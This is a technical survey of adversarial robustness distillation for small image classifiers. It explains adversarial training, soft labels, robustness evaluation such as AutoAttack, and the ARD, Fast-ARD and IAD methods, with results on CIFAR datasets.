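# Adversarial robustness distillation: training small robust models from a larger robust model's outputs

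## Adversarial training, soft labels and robustness tests

Adversarial robustness distillation, or adversarial distillation, trains small image classifiers to keep giving the right answer after someone has tampered with the image. A teacher network, usually the larger of the two, is first trained on tampered images, and its weights are then fixed. A student network also trains on tampered images, but its target is the teacher's output, either alone or combined with the correct answer. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for phones and other small devices, because the networks that best resist tampering are too big for them. Researchers have since changed almost every part of the method and found, surprisingly, that a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student.

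The method joins two older techniques, adversarial training and knowledge distillation.

### Attacks and adversarial training

A classifier turns the pixel values of an image into one raw score per class and picks the class with the highest score. An attacker makes an adversarial example by altering an image slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong but a person still sees the same object. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three widely used measures of the alteration's size: the number of altered pixels, the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the largest change to any single value. Work on adversarial distillation almost always uses the largest change and caps it at 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change any or all of them by up to 8 levels. Some papers give the cap as about 0.031, on a scale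 from 0 to 1.

An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel value must move to raise the network's loss (its measured error). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full 8/255 in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x′ ← Π [ x′ + η · sign( ∇ L(f(x′), y) ) ]

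x′ is the altered image so far, y the true class, f(x′) the network's output, L the loss and η the step size. The projection Π clips every value back to within 8/255 of the original image x. For training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 from a random starting point in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Without clipping, seven such steps could move a value by 14/255, which is beyond the 8/255 limit.

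Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over the weights: average of [ max over x′ of CE(y, f(x′)) ]

CE is the cross-entropy, which for a single true class is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that class. At each training step, the inner attack searches for the altered image with the highest loss, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the outer loss on that image. When both losses are cross-entropy, the method is called PGD-AT. The inner attack has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images with a large perturbation limit, the network fitted that narrow set of images and had no robustness to PGD. Training with strong inner attacks typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, and small networks gain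 less from it than large ones do.

The other standard method is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a network's errors under attack into two parts: images that it already gets wrong when unaltered, and images that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. Their objective has a term for each:

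CE(y, f(x)) + λ · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

KL, defined below, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term trains the network to classify clean images correctly. The second trains it to give the same answer before and after the attack, whether or not that answer is correct, so the label for the attacked image is the network's own output on the clean one. The second term has zero gradient at x′ = x, so the search starts from a slightly displaced image. The weight λ, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls the tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. When they raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. A method can therefore score better on one of these measures just by doing worse on the other.

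### Soft labels and temperature

Knowledge distillation began as a way to shrink networks and was unrelated to adversarial attacks. A hard label identifies only the true class, while a soft label, which a trained network can produce for any image, gives a probability for every class. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that the probabilities a soft label gives to wrong classes are informative. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far more likely to be mistaken for that than for a carrot. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a small one made 146. Training the small network to also match the large one's soft labels reduced its errors to 74.

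Raw scores become probabilities through the softmax function, which contains a temperature τ:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Suppose a network gives an image the raw scores 3 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. At temperature 30 they are 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. The order of the classes stays the same, but the small probabilities are now large enough to influence training. The student trains at the teacher's temperature and uses temperature 1 after training.

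To compare the two outputs, distillation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P_i · log(P_i / Q_i)

The KL divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical, and it is not symmetric. If the teacher's output is the 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 above and a student outputs 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the divergence is about 0.3 with the teacher first and about 0.2 with the student first. The literature has no settled order. For the same TRADES term, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the attacked image's output first, while Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, put the clean image's output first. Goldblum and colleagues write the student before the teacher. A likely cause is PyTorch, the software that most of the field uses. Its KL function takes the student's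 output as the first argument and the target as the second, but computes KL(target ‖ student). From here on, this report writes the target first, whatever order the original paper uses.

With S for the student, T for the teacher and a subscript for the temperature, the usual distillation loss is

(1 − α) · CE(y, S(x)) + α · τ² · KL( T_τ(x) ‖ S_τ(x) )

where α divides the weight between the hard label and the soft one. The factor τ² corrects a side effect of the temperature. The gradient of the KL term with respect to one of the student's raw scores is the difference between the two networks' probabilities for that class, divided by τ. At high temperatures that difference itself shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/τ, because both outputs flatten towards equal probabilities. The gradient as a whole therefore shrinks as 1/τ², which at temperature 30 makes it about 900 times weaker. Without the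 correction, the hard label would take over whenever someone raised the temperature.

### Defensive distillation and hidden gradients

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) were the first to try using distillation against attacks, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Their teacher was an ordinary network, not a robust one, trained at a high temperature. They used its soft labels to train a second network with the same architecture at the same temperature, then ran the second network at temperature 1. They expected soft labels to smooth the classifier, so that small changes to the image would have small effects. Their attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

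The following year, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained what had happened in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. To produce the cat probabilities above while training at temperature 30, a network needs raw scores 30 times larger (90, 60 and −30). At temperature 1, those scores give cat a probability that differs from 1 by about one part in ten trillion. Small changes to the image then barely change the probabilities, so the gradient is nearly zero and is little use to an attack that relies on it. This can happen even if the decision boundary has not moved. Carlini and Wagner divided the raw scores by the training temperature before computing gradients, made two other small changes to the attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. With the new attacks in their longer paper, they found adversarial examples for every image they tried on such networks.

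Goldblum and colleagues later tested this on CIFAR-10. Students distilled from an ordinary teacher at temperature 30 classified 93.5% to 94.9% of unaltered images correctly, but 0% under a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial distillation relies instead on soft labels from an adversarially trained teacher, which can help make the student robust.

Other defences failed as defensive distillation had. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference whose inventors claimed robustness even to attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them worked by making gradients useless, for example through randomness or steps that have no derivative. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training withstood the attacks, with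 47% accuracy. The paper also lists signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason: one large step works better than many small ones, attacks that don't use gradients work better than those that do, or a looser limit on changes to the image brings no more successes. Hiding gradients does not protect a model, because adversarial images still exist within the limit and an attacker can find them another way.

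### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack. Each measurement uses a particular attack, which can miss some adversarial examples, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20) was the usual test for years. Its two main weaknesses, according to Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, are the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when raw scores are large. They assembled four attacks under the name AutoAttack (AA), which needs no tuning for each new defence:

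- a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and restarts from the best point found so far;
- the same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradient at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

The second attack uses a loss that counters defensive distillation's trick of inflating the scores. In its basic form, the loss divides the gap between the true class's score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. This ratio is 1/4 for the scores 3, 2 and −1, and also for 90, 60 and −30, so scaling up the scores doesn't help the defender.

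Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. Even models with sound adversarial training scored slightly lower, with the Mądry model falling from 47.04% to 44.04% and the TRADES model from 56.43% to 53.08%. Many rival distillation methods differ by less than three points, so a PGD figure from one paper is not comparable with an AutoAttack figure from another. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a definitive one.

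Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, ran all the tests on the same networks, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with both Mądry and colleagues' settings and those from the TRADES paper, which differ in step size, among other things. They call PGD-AT "SAT", for standard adversarial training.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, Mądry settings | PGD, TRADES settings | AutoAttack |
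|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.65% | 19.26% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-AT | 83.38% | 56.41% | 49.11% | 51.11% | 45.83% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.93% | 57.49% | 52.66% | 53.68% | 49.23% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% | 60.87% | 55.33% | 56.61% | 53.08% |

An undefended network scores 19% robust accuracy under FGSM, so FGSM is not worth using as a measure of robustness. The two PGD columns differ by up to two points on the same network, so "PGD" does not refer to one fixed test. The choice of attack also changes the size of a method's lead. TRADES beats PGD-AT on the ResNet-18 by 2.6 points under the weaker PGD settings and by 3.4 under AutoAttack.

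Rice, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found robust overfitting, in which the loss on attacked training images keeps falling after a certain point in adversarial training while the loss on attacked test images rises. With an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, plain PGD-AT matched the best methods of the day, so some of the apparent progress since 2017 was due to when training stopped.

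Researchers now report the best checkpoint, the last one, or both. In Zi and colleagues' experiments, the PGD-AT ResNet-18 had an AutoAttack accuracy of 45.83% at its best checkpoint and 43.64% at its last, while the TRADES model had nearly the same accuracy at both (49.23% and 49.27%). Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last can therefore show a gain of about two points even when the methods are equally robust. Best-checkpoint figures also slightly overstate a method's robustness if researchers pick the checkpoint by its test-set score. Lee and Chung measure robust overfitting by the gap between best and last PGD-20 accuracy.

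### Datasets and networks

Nearly all the evidence comes from three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Robust accuracy drops steeply as the number of classes grows. Zi and colleagues used a much larger teacher for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, but it reaches only 60.86% accuracy on clean images and 30.03% under AutoAttack.

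The usual students are ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones and has a little over 2 million in its CIFAR version. Teachers are mostly WideResNets, which are named by depth and then width. WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, each ten times the standard width, and about 46 million weights, while WideResNet-70-16 has about 267 million. Goldblum and colleagues report that a WideResNet-34-10 has 20 times as many weights as MobileNetV2 and needs 70 times as many arithmetic operations per image.

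Several of the early papers used the TRADES WideResNet-34-10 in the last row of the table as a teacher. Many later teachers come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by AutoAttack accuracy. It covered more than 120 models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The strongest of these teachers that Lee and Chung study closely, a WideResNet-94-16, scores 73.71% on CIFAR-10, about 20 points above the TRADES teacher.

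## ARD: matching a robust teacher under attack

Goldblum and colleagues first tried to do adversarial training only once, by training a single robust teacher and then distilling it into any number of small students on clean images, which takes a fraction of the time of adversarial training. They suspected that an ordinary teacher's probabilities are unreliable for attacked images and that a robust teacher's would be better. It was unclear whether a student could gain any robustness this way, since it never trains on attacked images.

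On CIFAR-10, students learned robustness from a robust teacher using only clean images. Their only loss was the KL divergence between their outputs and the teacher's on those images, at temperature 30, with no hard labels. Students of an ordinary teacher had no robustness. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher, which had 44.46% robust accuracy under PGD-20, a MobileNetV2 student reached 38.21% and a ResNet-18 student 40.13%, or about 86% and 90% of the teacher's robust accuracy.

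The temperature made little difference. Robust accuracy was 35.44% at temperature 1 and between 38.2% and 38.7% at every setting from 10 to 100. Random flips and crops of the training images mattered more, raising robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%, probably because the student then matches the teacher at many more points. Adding images altered to fool the teacher brought robust accuracy only to 38.33%.

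### Robust teachers that pass on little

The same recipe failed with larger teachers and on a harder dataset. The students below are all MobileNetV2 networks trained on clean images without hard labels, and robust accuracy means accuracy under the PGD-20 attack.

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, robust | Student, clean | Student, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.75% | 0.0% | 93.53% | 0.0% |
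| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT ResNet-18 | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT WideResNet-34-10 | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.60% | 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT WideResNet-34-10 | 59.90% | 28.36% | 25.54% | 1.30% |

The student with 5.46% robust accuracy is 8 points more accurate on clean images than its teacher. This is odd because a network trained only to copy its teacher should also copy the teacher's mistakes. The teacher may have made almost no mistakes on the images the student trained on. Both networks used the same 50,000 training images, and a large network can fit those almost perfectly while still misclassifying 16% of the test images. The teacher's soft labels for the training images would then be close to hard labels, and training on them would amount to ordinary training, which typically gives more than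 90% clean accuracy and no robustness.

Later experiments support this reading. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, distilled one ResNet-18 into another on clean images, using teachers from different points in the same adversarial training run. The student's robust accuracy was nearly 40% with the teacher from epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and 0% with the one from epoch 200. The late teachers were still robust, and the gap between their highest and second-highest raw scores stayed small on test images. On training images, the gap had grown until it resembled an ordinary network's, and because the student trains on those images, it learns only from confident outputs.

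Seguin and colleagues also tested which parts of the soft label make the student robust. Their teacher from epoch 40 misclassified 19.6% of its own training images. A student trained on its unmodified outputs had 30.4% robust accuracy under the first two AutoAttack attacks. When they kept only the teacher's top class and its score, and shuffled the scores of the other nine classes, robust accuracy fell to 13.3%. When they then corrected the top class wherever the teacher had been wrong, the student had 92.1% clean accuracy and 0.1% robust accuracy. Even the teacher's errors on training images therefore contain information the student needs, and a teacher that fits those images perfectly makes no such errors.

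The difference between the two CIFAR-10 WideResNets also fits this account. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* found that TRADES reaches its published robustness only at an early checkpoint, before the network has finished fitting the training images. The TRADES teacher passed on more robustness than the PGD-AT teacher, whose 45.75% looks more like the result of a full training run. Size alone is a weaker explanation, since the two teachers have the same architecture. Lee and Chung later also traced such failures partly to confident teachers.

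On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the student reached only 25.54% clean accuracy, less than half its teacher's, so it had failed to copy the teacher even on clean images. Putting 5% of the weight on hard labels raised clean accuracy to 75.94% but left robust accuracy at 0.02%.

### The ARD loss

Goldblum and colleagues' remedy was to put the attack back into the student's training. Their method, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), repeats four steps for each batch of images:

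1. Take the teacher's output T_τ(x) on each clean image x.
2. Attack the student. From a random starting point, PGD takes ten steps of 2/255 to find an image x′ within 8/255 of x that raises CE(y, S(x′)), the student's cross-entropy with the hard label y. The teacher plays no part in this step.
3. Run the student on x′ and measure how far its output is from the teacher's output on x.
4. Adjust the student's weights to lower the outer loss:

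α · τ² · KL( T_τ(x) ‖ S_τ(x′) ) + (1 − α) · CE(y, S_τ(x))

Suppose the teacher gives a clean photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for truck, and the student gives the attacked version 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. PGD-AT would move the student towards 1, 0 and 0, while ARD moves it towards the teacher's probabilities. The TRADES target changes throughout training because it comes from the network being trained, whereas ARD's comes from a teacher that has already finished training.

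The second term of the loss is the ordinary classification loss on clean images with hard labels. By default α is 1, which removes this term, so the hard labels are used only to generate the attack.

Goldblum and colleagues tried four changes to the method, and none made the student more robust:

- A further KL term between the two networks' outputs on the clean image raised clean accuracy slightly and cut robust accuracy sharply.
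- Hard-label cross-entropy on the attacked image lowered robust accuracy.
- Using the teacher's output on the attacked image as the target lowered both accuracies.
- An attack that maximises the KL divergence, in place of cross-entropy, lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness.

Not all of these conclusions held in later work. Zi and colleagues trained more robust students than ARD's by combining the KL attack with a clean-image KL term in place of the hard-label one. Related work on networks whose robustness can be proved by computer gives some support for using clean images for the teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compares students that match a robust teacher's internal features on clean images with students that match its features on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, matching the clean features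 gave better results.

### The weight on the hard label

Goldblum and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10 with clean-image distillation and with ARD, varying α, the weight on the teacher's soft labels. Clean-image distillation used the PGD-AT ResNet-18 as the teacher and ARD used the TRADES WideResNet, so the two halves of the table differ in teacher as well as method.

| α | Clean-image distillation: clean | Clean-image distillation: robust | ARD: clean | ARD: robust |
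|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 76.86% | 38.21% | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| 0.99 | 82.93% | 28.36% | – | – |
| 0.95 | 91.58% | 9.65% | 84.70% | 46.28% |
| 0.90 | 92.34% | 7.96% | 86.58% | 41.16% |
| 0.70 | 92.33% | 7.54% | 90.57% | 25.18% |
| 0.50 | 92.14% | 2.73% | 83.00% | 13.09% |

In clean-image distillation, moving 1% of the weight to the hard labels lowers robust accuracy by 10 points, and moving 5% lowers it by almost 29. This is probably because the soft-label and hard-label terms conflict wherever the teacher is wrong or unsure. The soft label for such an image gives the true class a modest probability, while the hard-label term keeps falling until the student's probability for that class reaches 1. With no attacks in training, the student can lower the hard-label term by using any pattern that predicts the class, including faint ones that an attacker can easily erase. With 5% of the weight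 on the hard labels (α = 0.95), clean accuracy is already 15 points above the teacher's, so the student can no longer be reproducing most of the teacher's mistakes, which Seguin and colleagues found to carry information the student needs.

The hard labels may have more weight than α alone would give them. On the code page for their paper, Zi and colleagues warn that PyTorch's KL function by default divides by the number of classes as well as the batch size, and they list ARD among the affected methods. On CIFAR-10, this makes the KL term ten times smaller. If the experiments above used the default, an α of 0.95 weights the KL term about twice as heavily as the hard-label term, not 19 times as heavily. The same α would also give different mixtures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

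ARD loses robustness more slowly as α falls, because its KL term directly penalises any change an attack makes to the student's output. Even so, its robust accuracy is only 13.09% at an α of 0.5. The 83.00% clean accuracy in that row breaks the trend and may be an error. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, measured 91.65% clean and 20.73% robust accuracy for ARD with the same teacher and student architecture and equal weights on the two terms.

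Shao and colleagues measured 5.97% for clean-image distillation and concluded that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. They put half of the weight on hard labels, so their result is weak evidence about distillation from soft labels alone. The same limitation applies to their test on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs. Their ResNet-18 student there had 1.5% robust accuracy, compared with its teacher's 59.4%, at a perturbation limit of 0.003, which is less than one colour level. ARD trained very slowly on ImageNet and did not converge in their set-up.

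Their own method also avoids attacks during training. It penalizes differences between the student's and the teacher's input gradients, which describe how each network's loss responds to small changes in the pixels. If the student matches both the outputs and these gradients exactly, and both networks behave linearly within the permitted changes, the student is at least as robust as the teacher. Real students meet these conditions only approximately. The penalty raised robust accuracy from 5.97% to 17.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5% to 37.5% on ImageNet. Combining the penalty with ARD gave 27.50% on CIFAR-10, still with half of the weight on hard labels.

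### Gains over adversarial training

Goldblum and colleagues compared ARD with the two standard forms of adversarial training on the same MobileNetV2 architecture:

| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ARD, α = 1 | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| CIFAR-10, ARD, α = 0.95 | 84.70% | 46.28% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 55.62% | 22.80% |
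| CIFAR-100, ARD, α = 0.93 | 55.47% | 27.64% |

On CIFAR-10, ARD beats PGD-AT on both clean and robust accuracy at an α of 1, and beats TRADES on both at 0.95, so it improves robustness over each baseline without sacrificing clean accuracy. The TRADES WideResNet teacher has 56.61% robust accuracy, and the best student closes a little over a third of the gap between PGD-AT and that teacher. On CIFAR-100, where clean-image distillation had failed completely, ARD closes almost nine-tenths of the gap to a teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy.

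Goldblum and colleagues also tested PGD with 1,000 steps, PGD with 100 random restarts, FGSM with momentum, and DeepFool, which searches for the nearest decision boundary. ARD beat PGD-AT by 3.5 to 6.9 points on all four. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered ARD's accuracy by less than half a point, to 49.98%. These attacks all use gradients. Zi and colleagues later ran the gradient-free Square Attack on their own students, and ARD again beat PGD-AT, by 55.60% to 53.94% on MobileNetV2.

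The size of ARD's lead over PGD-AT is less certain. ARD's 50.42% is the best of five results at different temperatures, and the other four lie between 48.77% and 49.57%. The results show no trend with temperature, so much of the variation is probably chance, and the typical lead is closer to 2 points than to 3.5. The lead also depends on the baseline. When Zi and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 with both methods and compared each method's best checkpoint, ARD led PGD-AT by about 1 point under PGD and 2 under AutoAttack.

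### Students that beat their teachers

Some ARD students were more robust than their teachers. A ResNet-18 student of the PGD-AT ResNet-18 reached 51.21% accuracy under attack, compared with the teacher's 44.46%, and was also 3 points more accurate on clean images. A MobileNetV2 student of the same teacher reached 50.22% under attack with a fifth as many weights as the teacher.

A student trained with ARD can have higher robust accuracy than its teacher. ARD trains the student to match, while under attack, the teacher's output on the clean image. That output is correct far more often than the teacher's output under attack, because attacks often change the teacher's answer.

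Much of the gain, though, is due to a weak teacher. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, the PGD-AT MobileNetV2 is smaller than the PGD-AT ResNet-18 but more robust (46.90% versus 44.46%) and 4 points more accurate on clean images. Zi and colleagues' PGD-AT ResNet-18 scores 49% to 51% under PGD. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, a close variant of ResNet-18 reaches about 53% under PGD with early stopping. An ARD student at 51.21% is therefore more robust than its teacher, but not clearly more robust than a ResNet-18 can be with plain adversarial training.

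The MobileNetV2 teacher suggests a smaller gain. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled it into another MobileNetV2, robust accuracy rose by only about 1 point, from 46.90% to 47.95%. Zi and colleagues later used their own distillation method to train a ResNet-18 student that was more robust under AutoAttack than its ResNet-18 teacher, which had been trained with TRADES, so the effect does not depend on a badly trained teacher. They call it robust underfitting, meaning that one round of adversarial training leaves a network less robust than it could be, and a second round, with the first network as teacher, makes up part of the difference.

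The ResNet-18's weakness may even have made it a good teacher for clean-image distillation. Its accuracies are close to those of Seguin and colleagues' teacher from epoch 40 (74.0% clean and 41.5% robust), which they chose because it gave students the best balance of clean and robust accuracy. A network at that stage still gets many training images wrong and is unsure about others, so its outputs are far from hard labels. Goldblum and colleagues' teacher may have behaved the same way on its training images, but this is a guess based on its test scores.

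### ARD with ordinary teachers

Because ARD attacks the student during training, it can produce robust students even when the teacher has no robustness. A MobileNetV2 student reached 44.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20 with an ordinary ResNet-18 teacher, and 42.51% with an ordinary WideResNet teacher. Most of an ARD student's robustness thus comes from training on attacked images rather than from the teacher.

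The choice of teacher still matters. Both students of ordinary teachers were less robust than the PGD-AT MobileNetV2 (46.90%), so an ordinary teacher's soft labels were worse for robustness than hard labels. Replacing the ordinary ResNet-18 teacher with a robust ResNet-18 raised the student's robust accuracy by 5.6 points, from 44.61% to 50.22%, but lowered its clean accuracy by 4.7 points, from 84.18% to 79.47%. Part of the robust teacher's benefit therefore reflects the usual tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy.

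### Training time and Fast-ARD

ARD's target depends only on the clean image, so a researcher can compute the teacher's outputs once, before training the student, and store them. This saves time and memory when the teacher is many times larger than the student. Random crops and flips complicate storing the outputs, because the teacher's output changes slightly with each version of an image. To handle this in their clean-image experiments, Seguin and colleagues averaged the teacher's raw scores over several versions of each image and used that average as the image's only target.

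Attacking the student still takes up most of the training time. On one RTX 2080 Ti, training a MobileNetV2 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 41.06 hours with ARD, 41.09 hours with PGD-AT, and 5.13 hours with clean-image distillation. ARD therefore doesn't meet the original aim of avoiding an attack for every new student, and training the teacher takes additional time.

When the attack used in training was cut from ten steps to six, robust accuracy fell from 50.42% to 48.35%, and with four steps it fell to 46.49%, while clean accuracy rose from 82.63% to 84.28%. Lowering α to 0.95 has nearly the same effect on both measures, but Goldblum and colleagues recommend cutting steps instead because it also shortens training.

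Fast-ARD goes further by using a technique from "free" adversarial training. Computing how the loss depends on the weights already requires most of the computation for how it depends on the pixels, so Fast-ARD gets both gradients from a single backward pass. It uses the first to update the weights and the second to take one attack step. It repeats this m times on the same batch, building on the same perturbation each time, before moving to the next. To keep the total number of updates the same, it divides the number of epochs by m.

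| MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Free adversarial training, m = 4 | 82.63% | 23.13% |
| Fast-ARD, m = 4 | 83.51% | 37.07% |
| Free adversarial training, m = 8 | 72.30% | 27.96% |
| Fast-ARD, m = 8 | 76.38% | 36.85% |

Fast-ARD took 5.15 hours with m = 4 and 5.10 with m = 8, about an eighth of ARD's time. The teacher helps much more here than in full ARD, adding 14 points over free training at m = 4 and 9 at m = 8. But the student is 13 points less robust than one trained with full ARD from the same TRADES WideResNet.

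Goldblum and colleagues write that Fast-ARD also beats their most robust student from clean-image distillation, which takes the same time. Their figures support this only for students of the TRADES WideResNet, where Fast-ARD scored 37.07% and clean-image distillation scored 21.69%. The clean-image student of the weak ResNet-18 reached 38.21%, slightly more than Fast-ARD, though its clean accuracy was almost 7 points lower.

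## IAD: trusting the teacher in part

An ARD teacher was trained to resist attacks on itself, but distillation uses attacks that target the student. In *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) found that the teacher's accuracy on the student's attacked images kept falling during distillation on CIFAR-10, although the teacher's weights never changed. Their method, Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD), therefore trains the student to match both the teacher's output and its own output on the clean image.

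### Why the teacher does worse over time

Early in training the student is easy to fool, so an attack can exploit weaknesses that the teacher doesn't share. As the student becomes more robust, the attack has to find changes that would fool a robust network, and these are more likely to fool the teacher too. Zhu and colleagues add that the teacher was not trained on these harder images. Distillation probably also contributes, because it makes the student more like the teacher, and attacks transfer more easily between similar networks.

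Later work supports the idea that a fixed teacher is poorly prepared for attacks aimed at the student. Jung, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *PeerAiD*, trained a second network alongside the student and found that the second network withstood these attacks better than a pretrained robust teacher did.

ARD's labels come from clean images, so the decline doesn't directly affect them. But if a tiny change to an image makes the teacher fail, the teacher's output on the unchanged image may also be a poor guide to robust behaviour. The decline more directly affects methods that use the teacher's output on the attacked image as the label, because that label is then often wrong.

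### Three cases

Zhu and colleagues sort the training images by whether the teacher classifies the clean and attacked versions correctly:

| Teacher on the clean image | Teacher on the attacked image | Number of such images during training | What the student should trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Falls | The teacher |
| Right | Wrong | Rises | Partly the teacher, partly itself |
| Wrong | Wrong | Stays the same | Itself |

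When IAD relies on the student instead of the teacher, it trains the student to give the same output on the attacked image as on the clean one, as in the second term of TRADES.

Zhu and colleagues leave out a fourth case, in which the teacher is wrong on the clean image but right on the attacked one. They argue that an attack can only make a wrong prediction worse. That holds for the network under attack, which here is the student. The same perturbation could correct the teacher by accident, though this is probably rare.

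The advice for images that the teacher gets wrong both times is more doubtful. Seguin and colleagues found that a teacher's mistakes on training images can help make the student robust, at least when the student never trains on attacked images.

### The weight α

IAD doesn't sort images into these cases during training. It computes a weight for each image from the probability that the teacher gives to the true class y on the attacked image x′:

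α = T_y(x′)^β

An α near 1 means that the teacher withstands the student's attack, and 1 − α sets how much the student relies on itself. (This α is different from ARD's, which divides the weight between soft and hard labels.) Most of the experiments use a β of 0.1, which keeps α high even when the teacher's probability is low:

| Teacher's probability for the true class | α at β = 0.1 | 1 − α at β = 0.1 | 1 − α at β = 1 |
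|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, a teacher that gives the true class a probability of 0.1 is almost certainly wrong, since another class must have a higher probability unless all ten are equal. The weight on the student's own prediction is still only 0.21. The weight also doesn't depend on the teacher's prediction for the clean image, so it can't distinguish images the teacher gets wrong only under attack from those it always gets wrong.

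SAAD, a later method from Lee and Chung, weights images in nearly the opposite way, giving the teacher more weight when its output on the attacked image is uncertain.

### IAD-I and IAD-II

IAD-I extends ARD. It uses the same inner attack and adds a self term to the outer loss:

KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) ) + (1 − α) · KL( S(x) ‖ S(x′) )

This is the form for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the temperature is 1 and the hard label has no weight in the outer loss. The first term is ARD's and always has a weight of 1, so IAD-I trains the student to match the teacher even when the teacher is wrong on both images. At a teacher probability of 0.01, the self term makes up only about 27% of the total weight (0.37 out of 1.37).

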